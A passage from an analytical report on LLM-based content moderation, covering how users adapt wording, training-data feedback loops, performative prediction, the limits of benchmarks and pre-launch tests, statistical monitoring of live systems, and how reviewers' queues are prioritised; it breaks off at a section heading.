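Few public measurements exist of how the latest LLM moderators perform in African languages. *AfriHate* (2025) provides test material in these languages, labelled by native speakers who know the local culture, and baseline results for language models. Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, describes a TikTok moderator who spent his days watching videos he didn't understand. Meta claims to cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. This figure and the one in Chamisa's title can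 both be true, because a few large languages reach most people, often as a second language, but neither figure measures the error rate in a particular language such as Kiswahili.

### How users adapt

People change their wording when they think a platform penalises it. Elswah's participants described replacing letters with numbers, leaving the dots off Arabic letters and using a watermelon emoji for the Palestinian flag. One example was the greeting "blessed Friday", written without dots and with extra spaces. Hassan Slaieh, a journalist in Gaza, avoided the usual Arabic words for "martyr" and "prisoner" and put symbols or spaces between the letters of militant groups' names. Facebook took his page down anyway, and he had to start over for the 17th time.

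People who want to spread hatred can express it indirectly. According to the Oversight Board, Meta's systems missed a Polish post that used a joke about curtains in the colours of the transgender flag to encourage transgender people to kill themselves.

Disguised wording therefore doesn't reliably indicate a violation. A classifier that learns that dotless Arabic often appears in violations may also start to flag Friday greetings written that way, but one that ignores the disguise will miss threats. A researcher who had worked at a technology company told Elswah that users must keep inventing new codes, because retrained models learn the old ones.

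Users often have to guess what the platform penalises. A Moroccan influencer told Elswah that about 20,000 people usually watched each story, but barely 1,000 did when it mentioned Palestine. Instagram may have demoted those stories, or followers may have skipped them. Either way, the influencer has a reason to change the wording. Other participants said they hesitate before creating anything, and error rates don't count posts that were never written.

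### How removals become training data

Platforms train new models partly on past decisions, so one model's mistakes can affect the next. Suppose 1,000 posts in a month contain an ambiguous phrase, and 100 of them break the rules. The current model removes 300 posts, including 90 that break the rules and 210 that don't.

Other users can't reply to removed posts or explain the joke. The platform learns about its mistakes mainly through appeals. If users successfully appeal the removal of 21 permitted posts, its records still list the other 279 removed posts as violations. The 700 posts left up include 10 violations, but if nobody reports them, the records list all 700 as permitted.

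Engineers then use these records as training labels. In the records, 279 of 1,000 posts with the phrase, or about 28%, appear to break the rules, although the true rate is 10%. The next model gives posts with the phrase higher scores and removes more of them. Some harmless users stop using the phrase, which raises the share of violations among the remaining posts that contain it. If the engineers also test the new model on these records, it will look more accurate than it is.

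This loop occurs only if the platform treats every removal without a successful appeal as correct. If people label a random sample that includes posts the system left up, the estimate should be close to 10%. But they need to know the language, because people who misunderstand a dialect will put the same error into the random sample. Classifiers also learn from reviewers' wrong labels, so the rival accounts of the 77% figure might both be partly right.

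### Performative prediction

Even perfect labels don't remove the problem if users react to the model. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues analysed this in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, but in performative prediction the distribution, written D(θ), depends on the model in use, θ.

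Suppose a platform estimates what share of the posts containing a certain phrase break its rules, and demotes all posts with that phrase in proportion to the estimate, θ. Each month, engineers set θ to the true share from the month before. As the penalty grows, rule-breakers abandon the phrase faster than other users, so the true share falls as θ rises and equals 0.6 − 0.5θ.

| Month | Score in use | Actual share of violations |
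|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 45% |
| 4 | 45% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 37.5% | about 41% |

Each new score is exactly right for the previous month but wrong for the month in which it is used. The error halves each month, and the score settles at 40%, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data its use generates produces the same model.

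Retraining may never settle if users react more strongly. If the share of violations is 0.8 − θ, where θ is the model's score, the score alternates between 0% and 80% indefinitely. The paper proves that repeated retraining converges when ε < γ/β. Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, while γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises. With squared error, γ/β is 1 in this example. The score converges for the first group of users, whose sensitivity is 0.5, but not for the second, whose sensitivity is 1.

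A stable model can still give poor results. At the stable score of 40%, the platform still demotes the permitted posts, which make up 60% of those containing the phrase, and some rule-breakers have moved to other phrases. The paper distinguishes a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest expected loss after accounting for users' reactions.

### Updating a policy in words

Supporters of LLM moderators argue that these problems shrink when a platform can update its policy in words. The argument is strong when the rules change. A classifier needs relabelled examples, whereas an LLM moderator could have started using Meta's November 2023 wording as soon as someone put it in the prompt. In the Bluesky experiment, a written policy worked about as well as past decisions, which supports this argument.

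An LLM moderator with fixed weights also doesn't learn from recent removals, which breaks the feedback loop in the training data. The loop returns if the company trains the model further on its past decisions.

Changes of meaning are harder to handle because somebody has to notice them before anyone can write them down. Perhaps nobody will notice a new meaning in a language that few of a company's staff speak. A company could quickly add a line about the juice box emoji to the prompt, but the model would still have to distinguish hatred from a parent's post about packed lunches. Chance and Chang's test with reclaimed slurs showed that a definition in the prompt doesn't guarantee this. CyberWell expects language models to help platforms enforce rules at scale, but still lists coded language and humour among the open problems.

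A change in the mix of content can lower precision even if the policy is perfectly worded, since precision depends on prevalence.

Events can also make the policy itself unsuitable. Religion Unplugged's *Oversight Board Urges Meta To Address Information Gaps After Syria Case* reports that in December 2024, as the armed group HTS advanced on Damascus, Meta automatically removed a post of a speech to HTS fighters within minutes, under its policy on dangerous organisations. HTS took the city the next day. A majority of the Oversight Board found the removal inconsistent with Meta's human rights responsibilities and said that the policy had to change. An LLM moderator following the existing policy might well have removed the post too. Meta could have changed the policy text quickly, but only after deciding how to treat a banned group that was about to take over a capital.

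It is less clear that an LLM moderator would have handled the Al-Shifa video better. It could have used the caption and might have classified the post as condemning the attack. But it would have worked from a policy whose introduction conflicted with its specific rule, and it could not have applied a warning screen unless Meta had given it the ability to do so.

Rewriting the policy does not stop users from reacting to it either. In the performative prediction example, whether the score settles depends on how strongly users respond, and retraining daily instead of monthly would not change that. Faster updates would let a platform catch a new coded term sooner, but they would also give people with innocent purposes less time to learn which words now trigger moderation.

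## What testing before launch fails to show

Before launching a new model, prompt or threshold, engineers test the system on posts for which they believe they know the correct decisions. They count its mistakes and decide whether to launch on the assumption that it will make mistakes at about the same rate on the platform.

Judging a moderation system by its pre-launch test score is sound if the test posts resemble live ones, the labels are right, the average score reflects the mistakes that matter, and the tested component behaves the same way inside the full system. If any of these assumptions is false, the score may be just as good.

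### Old removals as test material

Test posts taken from a platform's own record of removals include only violations that the old system was able to find. The record is an obvious source because it contains many violations, each already labeled.

ModerationBench, the set of 4,000 Bluesky posts mentioned earlier, shows how much this can matter. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts and 11.9 million moderation labels between March and December 2025, and built four groups of 1,000 posts. The first is a random sample. The second contains posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine labels such as "rude" and "self-harm". The third contains the unlabelled posts closest in meaning to the labelled ones. The fourth contains posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets, that rarely break the rules. Two of the researchers judged every post independently, and a colleague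 settled disagreements.

The researchers judged 34.6% of the lookalike posts unsafe, although Bluesky had acted on none of them. They searched where misses were likely, so this is not Bluesky's overall miss rate. But a test using only labelled posts would have left out many violations. The researchers also judged about 16% of the labelled posts safe.

They then gave several models Bluesky's full policy. Google's Gemini 3.5 did best on the random posts:

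| Posts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by Bluesky | 88% | 97% |
| Unlabelled lookalikes | 80% | 87% |
| Random sample | 55% | 67% |

Precision falls partly because violations are rarer in the random sample. Recall doesn't depend on prevalence, so its fall suggests that the violations in ordinary traffic were harder to recognise. The recall of GPT-5.6 and two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, was 30 to 40 percentage points lower on the random posts than on the labelled ones. The random sample contained only about 27 violations, so Gemini's true recall could plausibly be from 45% to 85%, but even 85% is well below 97%.

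The annotators were not professional moderators, and Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be posts that Bluesky's staff would have left up on purpose.

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, reused the Bluesky posts in October 2026 to test Jev and Laya, two models that return a choice and a probability instead of text. They replaced each image with a written description and pooled the four groups. Jev, the better of the two, classified 84.4% of the posts correctly, and 87.4% when its input included the five most similar posts with their correct labels.

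About 30% of the pooled posts were unsafe, compared with 2.7% of the random ones. The published scores imply that Jev, with the similar posts, caught about 82% of violations and wrongly flagged about 10% of permitted posts. If those rates held for ordinary traffic, precision would drop from 77% to about 18%. Actual precision would probably be higher, because the pooled set has unusually many borderline posts.

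The new benchmark's most useful addition is its data on confidence, because an operator might let software decide the posts on which it is confident and send the rest to people. On the Bluesky posts, Jev's confidence was at least 0.8 for 72% of decisions, and 94% of those were right. On a set of Reddit comments, where the task was to pick the broken rule or none, Jev was that confident about 41% of decisions, and only 68% of those were right. An operator who chose the 0.8 cut-off from the Bluesky results would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the Reddit comments.

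### Whether the labels are right

A test score measures agreement with the labels, so a change in labelling can look like a change in the content itself. Meta reported that the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. The company attributed the rise to better training for the reviewers who label the samples and to changes in how they work, so there was apparently no matching change in what people posted.

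Wrong labels can also reverse a comparison between two systems. On a test of 10,000 posts, for example, human reviewers might actually make 500 mistakes and a model 435, or 13% fewer. Suppose the people who labelled the test got 200 posts wrong, and the reviewers, who had the same training, made the same 200 mistakes. The test would count those as correct, reducing the reviewers' total to 300. If the model judged all 200 posts correctly, the test would count those judgments as mistakes, raising its total to 635, more than twice the reviewers' total.

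The bias can also favour the model. According to The Decoder, Meta's models learned from past decisions by human reviewers, so they may share the misunderstandings of whoever labels the test. Meta says it compares the models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, which should reduce this problem. But this comparison makes it harder to show that a model is better than those reviewers, since every disagreement with them may count against it.

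Meta said in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to help measure the prevalence of violations. If similar models moderate the platform and label the samples used for that measurement, a violation that both misclassify as harmless will stay up and be missing from the count.

Even careful reviewers disagree about how to label some posts. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed about a post, two members of Majumdar's team independently judged which model's decision was better. Their agreement scored only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When one model had labeled a post rude and the other safe, the two researchers made the same choice only 40% of the time.

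### Correct answers for the wrong reasons

Most moderation benchmarks give each text a single label, safe or unsafe, even though a policy contains several separate criteria. A model can match the labels without applying any one criterion correctly. In September 2026, Danting Zhang, Bei Peng and Robert Loftin tested this in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*.

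The same text can be safe under one criterion and unsafe under another. A text is unsafe under the appearance criterion if its language is strongly offensive, under the intention criterion if its author supports harm, and under the demonstration criterion if it contains steps or details that somebody could copy. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe under the intention criterion but safe under the demonstration criterion, because it asks for instructions but doesn't give any.

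Existing datasets have no separate labels for these criteria, so the researchers created the labels with a method called DECO. GPT-4.1, whose prompt did not include the criteria, scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive words, practical steps and approval of harm. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. For example, a text was unsafe under the demonstration criterion if it scored above 3 for a harmful theme and above 4 for either practical steps or vivid detail.

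The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on texts from four moderation datasets, with one criterion per prompt. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the models matched 90% to 94% of the original labels. But when the intention and demonstration criteria required different answers for the same text, the models got both answers right only 6% to 17% of the time. On the other three datasets, they did so 22% to 53% of the time.

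Random guessing would get both answers right 25% of the time, while a model that always gave the same answer under both criteria would score zero. The low ToxicChat scores therefore suggest that the models largely treated harmful intent and usable instructions as the same thing.

High accuracy also concealed missed violations within a single criterion. On a dataset of public comments, Gemini was 92% accurate on the intention criterion but caught only 25% of the few violations.

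The correct answers came from GPT-4.1 and a few formulas, so they may be unreliable. To check them, Zhang and colleagues asked five people with research experience in language processing to label 200 texts, with extra examples of the difficult pairs. The majority agreed with 84% of the intention labels and 98% of the demonstration labels, so both labels matched the majority for at least 82% of the texts. Bad labels are therefore unlikely to explain pair scores as low as 6%. But the check was small, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other on intention only 71% of the time. The models tested are also old for late 2026. Newer ones may do better, but a benchmark with one label per text wouldn't show whether they do.

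Mazzoni and Failla found a similar gap using different labels. On a dataset built around Facebook's hate speech policy, Laya flagged every violation but assigned the correct policy category, out of 41, to only about 10% of them.

This matters most when a platform changes one rule and keeps the others. If it decides to allow crude language but still ban threats, a model that treats the two as one category will keep removing crude jokes, and the platform could not have predicted this from the model's score on the old benchmark.

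### A tested part in an untested system

ModerationBench evaluates each post on its own. On a real platform, whether a reply is rude may depend on the conversation above it, and the harmful part of a post may be behind a link. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also left out video and sound.

Cost affects which posts a model processes. In tests, Gemma 4 handled about 49 posts a minute with text and images, or roughly 70,000 a day. A platform with a billion posts a day would need about 14,000 copies of the model to process them all. It is more likely to use cheap filters to choose a small share of posts for the model. If the filters send 80% of violations to the model and the model catches 90% of those, the system catches 72%. The posts that reach the model will also be harder on average than a random sample.

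A model's score doesn't reflect faults in the software around it. Discord's wrongful bans came from the step after detection, and a bug caused Meta's sudden rise in false positives in late 2025.

A company may even replace the model it tested. The Decoder, summarising the *Financial Times*, reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Test results for Gemini would be little help in predicting which posts Muse Spark gets wrong, even if the two models had the same average score.

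### Errors too rare to appear in a test

Suppose engineers run a system on 10,000 independent test posts and find no serious errors, such as the removal of a hospital's emergency notice. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. So at 95% confidence, the test rules out only rates above 0.03%. A rate of 0.03% would produce 30,000 serious errors over 100 million decisions.

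If a system makes no serious errors in n test trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its serious error rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To be that confident that the system would make no more than 100 serious errors per 100 million decisions, engineers would need about 3 million trials without a serious error, and someone would have to check them all.

Testing on a random sample sets only a loose limit on the share of rare violations a system misses. If 0.1% of posts break a rule, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten violations. A system that catches all ten could still miss up to 26% of such violations on the platform, at 95% confidence.

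These calculations also assume that the trials are independent. If the engineers made their 10,000 test posts by rewording 100 originals, the test may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, which would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 3%. Testing only English posts, however many, can't establish a limit on the error rate in Kiswahili.

The true rate may be far below the upper limit, or even zero. Engineers can also lower the limit by testing the posts most likely to cause errors. If only posts about elections could trigger a certain error, and these are 1% of traffic, then 10,000 clean trials on election posts lower the limit from 30,000 errors in 100 million decisions to 300. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, can find rare failures with far fewer trials, though it can't show how common they are. Both methods depend on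 somebody suspecting the right kind of post, and few people would have thought to test a nudity classifier on onions.

### Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes

In a statement quoted by Dupré, Meta says that its language models made 13% fewer mistakes and found 10% more violations on average in its "latest tests". Heise online reports that these tests were internal. In its statements, Meta doesn't say how many posts it used, how it chose them, who labelled them, which languages they were in or how serious the mistakes were.

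Without a breakdown by language, the average could hide a large loss for some users. For example, the test could be 90% in major languages, where the models make 20% fewer mistakes than people, and 10% in neglected languages, where they make 50% more. If the human error rate is the same in both groups, the models would make 13% fewer mistakes overall (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 of the human rate).

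A drop in total mistakes could also hide a rise in serious ones, because a wrongly deleted comment and a wrongly disabled business account may each count as one mistake. A 13% improvement doesn't show the original error rate either, since it could be a fall from 10% to 8.7% or from 1% to 0.87%.

The gains probably vary a lot. Meta says that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, its AI caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If that area was part of the 13% average, the models must have improved much less in some other areas, or done worse. But the tests may have covered different systems. Reports in June and November also gave the same two figures, 13% and 10%, as the "latest" results, which is odd because Meta was changing models around the middle of the year.

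Meta has promised to move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology has consistently beaten its existing systems "in all of our tests". How strict this standard is depends on what the tests cover, because a new system can outperform the existing ones in every test and still do badly in a language that none of the tests includes.

Testing many models also weakens the standard. A model that is no better than the old system has about a one-in-32 chance of beating it by luck in all five independent tests. If a team tries 30 such models, there is a 61% chance that at least one will win all five. Meta could largely prevent this by requiring a clear margin of victory or by retesting the winner on new posts, but it hasn't said whether it does either.

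Even if the models' error rate is 13% lower than people's, users could experience more mistakes in total if the models make more decisions. The total rises once the number of decisions grows by more than about 15%. For example, people making 100 million decisions with a 5% error rate would make 5 million mistakes, while models making 120 million decisions with a 4.35% error rate would make 5.22 million.

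The number of decisions could quite plausibly grow by more than 15%, since one attraction of these systems is that Meta can increase their capacity in any language. More mistakes wouldn't necessarily make the platform worse, because some of the extra decisions would remove violations that nobody would otherwise have reviewed. But users can't tell from the 13% figure whether wrongful removals will become more common.

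Results from the live platform are better evidence than the tests, and they are partly encouraging. Meta reports that the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Prevalence reflects missed violations. Facebook's overall precision hardly changed between late 2025 and mid-2026, but that figure covers every moderation system, not just the language models.

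### Shadow tests and limited releases

Shadow testing removes much of the doubt about whether the test posts are realistic, because it uses live traffic, with its real languages, slang and rarity of violations. It is also an efficient way to compare a new system with the old one. If the two disagree on 1% of a million posts, reviewers need to label only those 10,000 to find out which is more accurate, but this won't reveal the posts that both systems get wrong.

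In a shadow test, the new system's decisions have no effect, so the test can't show what they would cause. Users don't change their wording in response, strikes don't build up, and nobody appeals. If Discord had tested its image matching this way, it would have counted the false matches but might never have run the faulty code that turned an upload pause into a ban. A shadow test also covers only the weeks in which it runs, so one that ended in August would have included no traffic from the No Kings protest in October.

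A limited release lets the new system act on a small share of users, or in a few countries. At this stage, the software that carries out the decisions also runs, and users can react and complain. Meta reports one such test, of an AI system that detects fake shopping sites more broadly, in which views of ads involving scams and other serious violations fell by 7%. This result is more useful than a benchmark score because it measures what people saw. But Meta doesn't say how large the test was, how long it lasted or how many honest advertisers the system blocked.

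A rare fault can easily go unnoticed in a small release. Discord's bug wrongly banned about 8,200 of more than 200 million users in roughly nine weeks. In a release to 1% of users, it would have banned about 82 people, or nine a week. Their complaints would have been mixed in with those from everyone else who thought their ban was a mistake. The engineers might still have noticed the bug by comparing the ban rate in the release group with the rate among other users, if ordinary bans were rare enough for nine more a week to stand out.

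A trial's results also depend on which users it includes. A trial in New Zealand would reveal little about how well a system moderates Algerian Arabic. If a new filter covers only 1% of accounts, spammers lose little and have hardly any reason to change their methods. They may adapt only after the full launch, and the trial's results would then no longer apply.

### Comparing the models with human reviewers

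Meta's best defence is that its models are replacing human reviewers, who also make mistakes. Reviewers get tired, work in a hurry and may not speak the dialect they are reviewing. Nobody asked for their error rates by language before they started work. If the models are better, delaying them would also do harm, which in the example above would be 650,000 avoidable mistakes for every 100 million decisions left to people.

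Human review is also poorly measured, so it would be unfair to reject a model for failing a test that no human reviewer has taken. Meta publishes precision for people and software combined, and admits that the people who label its samples sometimes make mistakes. Aswad and colleagues think independent oversight is necessary whether people or AI do the moderating.

This argument is convincing against anyone who demands perfection, but it is weaker as a defence of the evidence Meta has released. A lower average doesn't rule out the large, sudden failures that come from running one model everywhere. A company could also combine models and human reviewers, using models where they do better and keeping reviewers for the languages and rules where they don't. To decide where to use each, it would need results broken down by language and rule, which the average leaves out.

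Meta could also improve the poor measurement of human review. To calculate that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people, Meta must have measured how many mistakes people make, at least on its test posts. It could publish both error rates for each major language and type of violation. The Oversight Board has had early, confidential access to the new system and is preparing a report on how companies should use language models for moderation, so it may be able to ask for those figures.

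## How companies monitor and correct systems in use

A company has to keep measuring a system while it runs, because pre-launch tests can't cover slang or bugs that appear later. Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023), in *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, interviewed platforms and software vendors about this for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The interviewees thought that changes in user behaviour were the most common cause of model failure. Their usual check was to have people judge a sample of the model's live decisions.

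### From alarm to repair

Suppose an update makes a threat classifier misread the Kiswahili phrase *nitakupigia simu* ("I will phone you") as a threat. In an idealised control loop, the company already draws two random samples every day, one from the posts its system removed, to measure precision, and one from those it left up, to find missed violations.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that about 84% of the posts Bluesky had flagged were harmful, but that Bluesky had flagged only 22% of the harmful posts in a random sample. A company therefore needs to check both the posts it flags and a random sample of posts.

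People who speak Kiswahili label a sample of posts without seeing what the system decided. Analysts then estimate error rates separately for each language and policy, and software alerts an engineer when an estimate leaves its normal range.

The engineer reads the wrongly removed posts, notices the phrase and looks for what changed. The date alone may not help much, because the largest platforms deploy around a thousand new models a day, according to Winder and colleagues. She needs logs that record which version of which model made each decision. She may also need the training data, which the company may have deleted under its own privacy rules.

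If the update caused the fault, the company can stop further mistakes by going back to the previous version. Some companies do this automatically. If users have changed their language instead, the old version may be no better.

After rolling back a faulty model, the company still has to find every post it removed, judge those posts again and restore the permitted ones. It also has to cancel the strikes from wrongful removals and recalculate the penalties that followed. A user with seven strikes, three of them caused by the fault, should drop to four and regain the ability to post.

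Finally, the staff review the incident. They add the phrase to the pre-launch tests and work out how long each stage took, because a one-hour repair is of little use if the alarm took three weeks to go off.

Few small platforms can run such a loop. Some that Winder and colleagues interviewed measured performance only every few weeks or months, and engineers sometimes did the labelling themselves. Platforms that buy a model from a vendor still need to measure its performance, because vendors often guarantee response times but rarely the quality of moderation.

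### What it costs to notice a fall in precision

Suppose a company wants to notice when precision falls from 90% to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm when the fall is real (statisticians call this 80% power). If p₁ and p₂ are the old and new precision, the number of labelled removals it needs from each period is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

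The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With 0.90 and 0.85, the formula gives a sample size of about 680. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89% would require nearly 15,000.

Fifty languages and 20 policies make 1,000 combinations. At about 700 labels for each, the company needs about 700,000 labels per period. If each label takes a minute, that is about 11,700 hours of work, or a week's work for about 290 full-time people if the period is a week. A very large platform could afford this, but finding enough qualified speakers of each language may be harder than paying them. Some combinations also won't have 700 removals in a week.

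Combining the languages would reduce the number of labels needed but hide faults in individual languages. If Kiswahili accounts for 2% of removals and its precision falls from 90% to 50%, overall precision falls only to 89.2%. Detecting that drop would take about 23,000 labels per period from the combined removals, but only about 20 from Kiswahili removals alone.

Running 1,000 checks also produces false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, about 25 checks will show a fall in precision each period, and another 25 will show a rise. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, calculate that 100 independent checks, each with a 2.5% false alarm rate, have a 92% chance of producing at least one. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 1,000 combinations below 5%, the company would need about 2,100 labels for each, or 2.1 million in total. It might instead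 take a second sample after each alarm, which costs much less but delays the diagnosis.

Monitoring missed violations takes more labels because they are rare among the posts left up. If 0.2% of those posts break a rule, detecting a rise to 0.4% takes about 11,700 labels per period for a single combination.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, reduces this cost by sampling unevenly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year. The system is more likely to select posts that many people have seen and that a safety model rates as risky. To correct for this, it gives less weight to posts that were more likely to be selected. For example, a post with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth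 as much.

The method finds 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. A large language model then labels the posts, which costs about 95% less than human review and takes less than a day instead of days or weeks. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy, Pinterest can usually detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly prevalence of violations, such as a rise from 0.100% to 0.105%.

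A change of that size alerts an engineer. Staff run the labelling again on the same posts and send those that affected the estimate most to experts, who decide whether the rise is real. This check is needed because violations are rare. If 0.1% of views go to violations and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of the violations it reports will be false.

The *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how Pinterest tests the labelling model against expert-labelled posts. Pinterest also sends a random part of each day's sample for human review. Dobi and colleagues found that day-to-day changes often come less from sampling error than from ambiguous cases and shifts in what people post, so buying more labels doesn't always help.

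This is unusually detailed evidence that daily monitoring is practical, although Pinterest doesn't disclose the prevalence figures. The system measures only what users saw, so Pinterest would need a separate sample of removed posts to detect wrongful removals.

### Comparing the alarms

Companies can watch other signals while they wait for labels. The number of removals is available within minutes and costs almost nothing to track. It will show when a filter breaks and removes everything or nothing. But suppose a system normally makes 880 removals, 80 of them wrong, and a bug doubles the wrong ones. Total removals rise by only 9%, which on many days would look like ordinary variation.

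Broad statistical alarms can miss a change in one type of comment. In an experiment on public comments, *DriftGuard* (2026) compared an alarm for changes in the overall mix of comments with alarms for attacks on people's identity. When the share of identity attacks rose by about three percentage points, the identity-attack alarms went off but the overall alarm did not. The model's average toxicity score also barely changed, even though the model had become more likely to miss toxic comments.

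Companies can also use successful appeals to check whether a system makes too many wrong removals. Suppose a company wants no more than 3% of its removals to be wrong, and it reverses 47,000 out of a million on appeal. If those reversals were deserved, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, show that the company would still have missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were undeserved. The company could find this out without waiting for every appeal, because reversals would pass the 3% limit of 30,000 once about 64% of the successful appeals had arrived. If the system were heading for 150,000 reversals, 20% would be enough.

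A low count of successful appeals is much less informative. Many users never appeal, and a company can reduce the count by rejecting more appeals. Agarwal and colleagues also warn against testing the appeals data against the highest error rate that a sampled audit allows. If moderation gets worse and the audit measures this correctly, that limit rises too, so the test raises no alarm. An alarm most likely means that the appeals and audit records cover different decisions. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how often any of these checks would catch a real fault.

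A company can also run a second model on the same posts and count how often the two disagree. A sudden rise suggests that one of them has started to behave differently, but someone still has to find out which one is wrong.

| Alarm | Speed | Cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled precision | About a day with a model as labeller, days or weeks with people | High, at about 700 labels per language and policy | Missed violations, and mistakes the labellers share |
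| Removal volume | Minutes | Almost none | Faults that barely change the total |
| Overturn rate | Days or weeks | Low, because staff handle the appeals anyway | Users who don't appeal, and wrongly rejected appeals |
| Disagreement between models | Minutes or hours | Computing for a second model | Mistakes both models make |

Alerts also work only if someone acts on them. In the Colombian cartoon case, the overturn rate triggered an alert, but the image stayed in the match bank.

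### Checking decisions that nobody may read

Sampling is harder when nobody at the company is allowed to read the content. Some AI companies promise business customers that no employee will see their requests. These companies can count how many requests a guardrail (a filter for dangerous requests and attacks) blocks, but they can't check whether it blocked the right ones. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, October 2026) tested whether a second model could do the checking.

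The second model processes the guardrail's decision and, in the main version, the full text of the request, then predicts whether the decision was correct. No person reads the request. A stricter version hides the text from the second model too, by removing personal details and turning the request into a string of 3,072 ones and zeros, with some random noise added.

The Microsoft researchers used 13 public datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary ones. They trained or instructed the second model with examples from 12 of them, tested it on the thirteenth, and repeated this until each dataset had been the test set. This imitates the situation of a company that can label old public data but not its customers' requests.

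The three guardrails checked were right about 58%, 68% and 69% of the time on average. The most successful checker was GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples in its prompt, which correctly judged 76% to 84% of the decisions, depending on the guardrail and the version of the prompt. That is 9 to 26 percentage points better than assuming the guardrail was always right, with the largest gains for the weakest guardrail. The strict version beat that assumption by only one point with one guardrail and three with another, and did slightly worse with the third.

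Some of the other checkers also gave a probability that each decision was correct. These probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average even in the best case, but they were useful for ranking decisions. An operator could accept only the highest-ranked 37.5% to 52% of a guardrail's decisions, of which 15% would be wrong, and send the rest to a more expensive model.

Faulkner and colleagues recommend using CorrectGuard to choose which decisions to recheck, and advise against using it to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy. The guardrails in their test were wrong about a third of the time or more, while a system on ordinary traffic is wrong far less often. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 280 wrong, and a checker is right about 84% of the time on both correct and incorrect decisions. The checker would find about 235 of the mistakes but would also flag about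 16,000 correct decisions.

### Choosing what people review

Reviewers can't check every post, so a company has to decide which ones they see first. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, found that sending reviewers the posts about which the model was least certain consistently worked better than sending them the posts with the highest toxicity scores. If a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of a violation, a reviewer will overturn the model's decision on only one such post in 20, compared with half of the posts that score 0.5. This method depends on the scores reflecting real uncertainty, which those of LLM moderators often don't.

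Meta ranks its queue by severity and reach as well as uncertainty. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a measure at the company that adds a constant to a post's predicted future views and multiplies the sum by the post's severity. The constant gives a severe post some weight even when few people are likely to see it.

Reach is hard to predict, and waiting to review a post can sometimes help. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, give an example in which one text post and one video arrive every hour, and a reviewer can check only one item an hour. The text gets two views an hour for five hours. The video gets three in the first hour, then either gets none or goes viral and gets six an hour for the next four. If both outcomes are equally likely, the video averages 15 views and the text gets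 10, so the usual rules always put the new video first. But if the reviewer checks the text first, half of the videos will stop getting views and won't need a review, and she can still review a viral one an hour later.

The researchers, two of whom work at Meta, turned this idea into a ranking rule and simulated it using real viewing patterns from YouTube and made-up probabilities of a violation. Their rule reduced views of violating content by at least 3.6% compared with the rules platforms use now, across a wide range of staffing levels. It also needed 11% to 20% fewer hours of review to prevent the same number of harmful views. The savings on a real platform could differ because the probabilities were made up.

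A queue that minimises harmful views doesn't help people whose posts the system has already removed. Removed posts get no views, so a wrongly deleted hospital notice would have no priority. The company would need a separate queue for removals that could do serious harm if they were wrong. It also can't use the results from either queue to estimate its overall error rate, because the posts in them are not a random sample.

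### Whether the second opinion is independent

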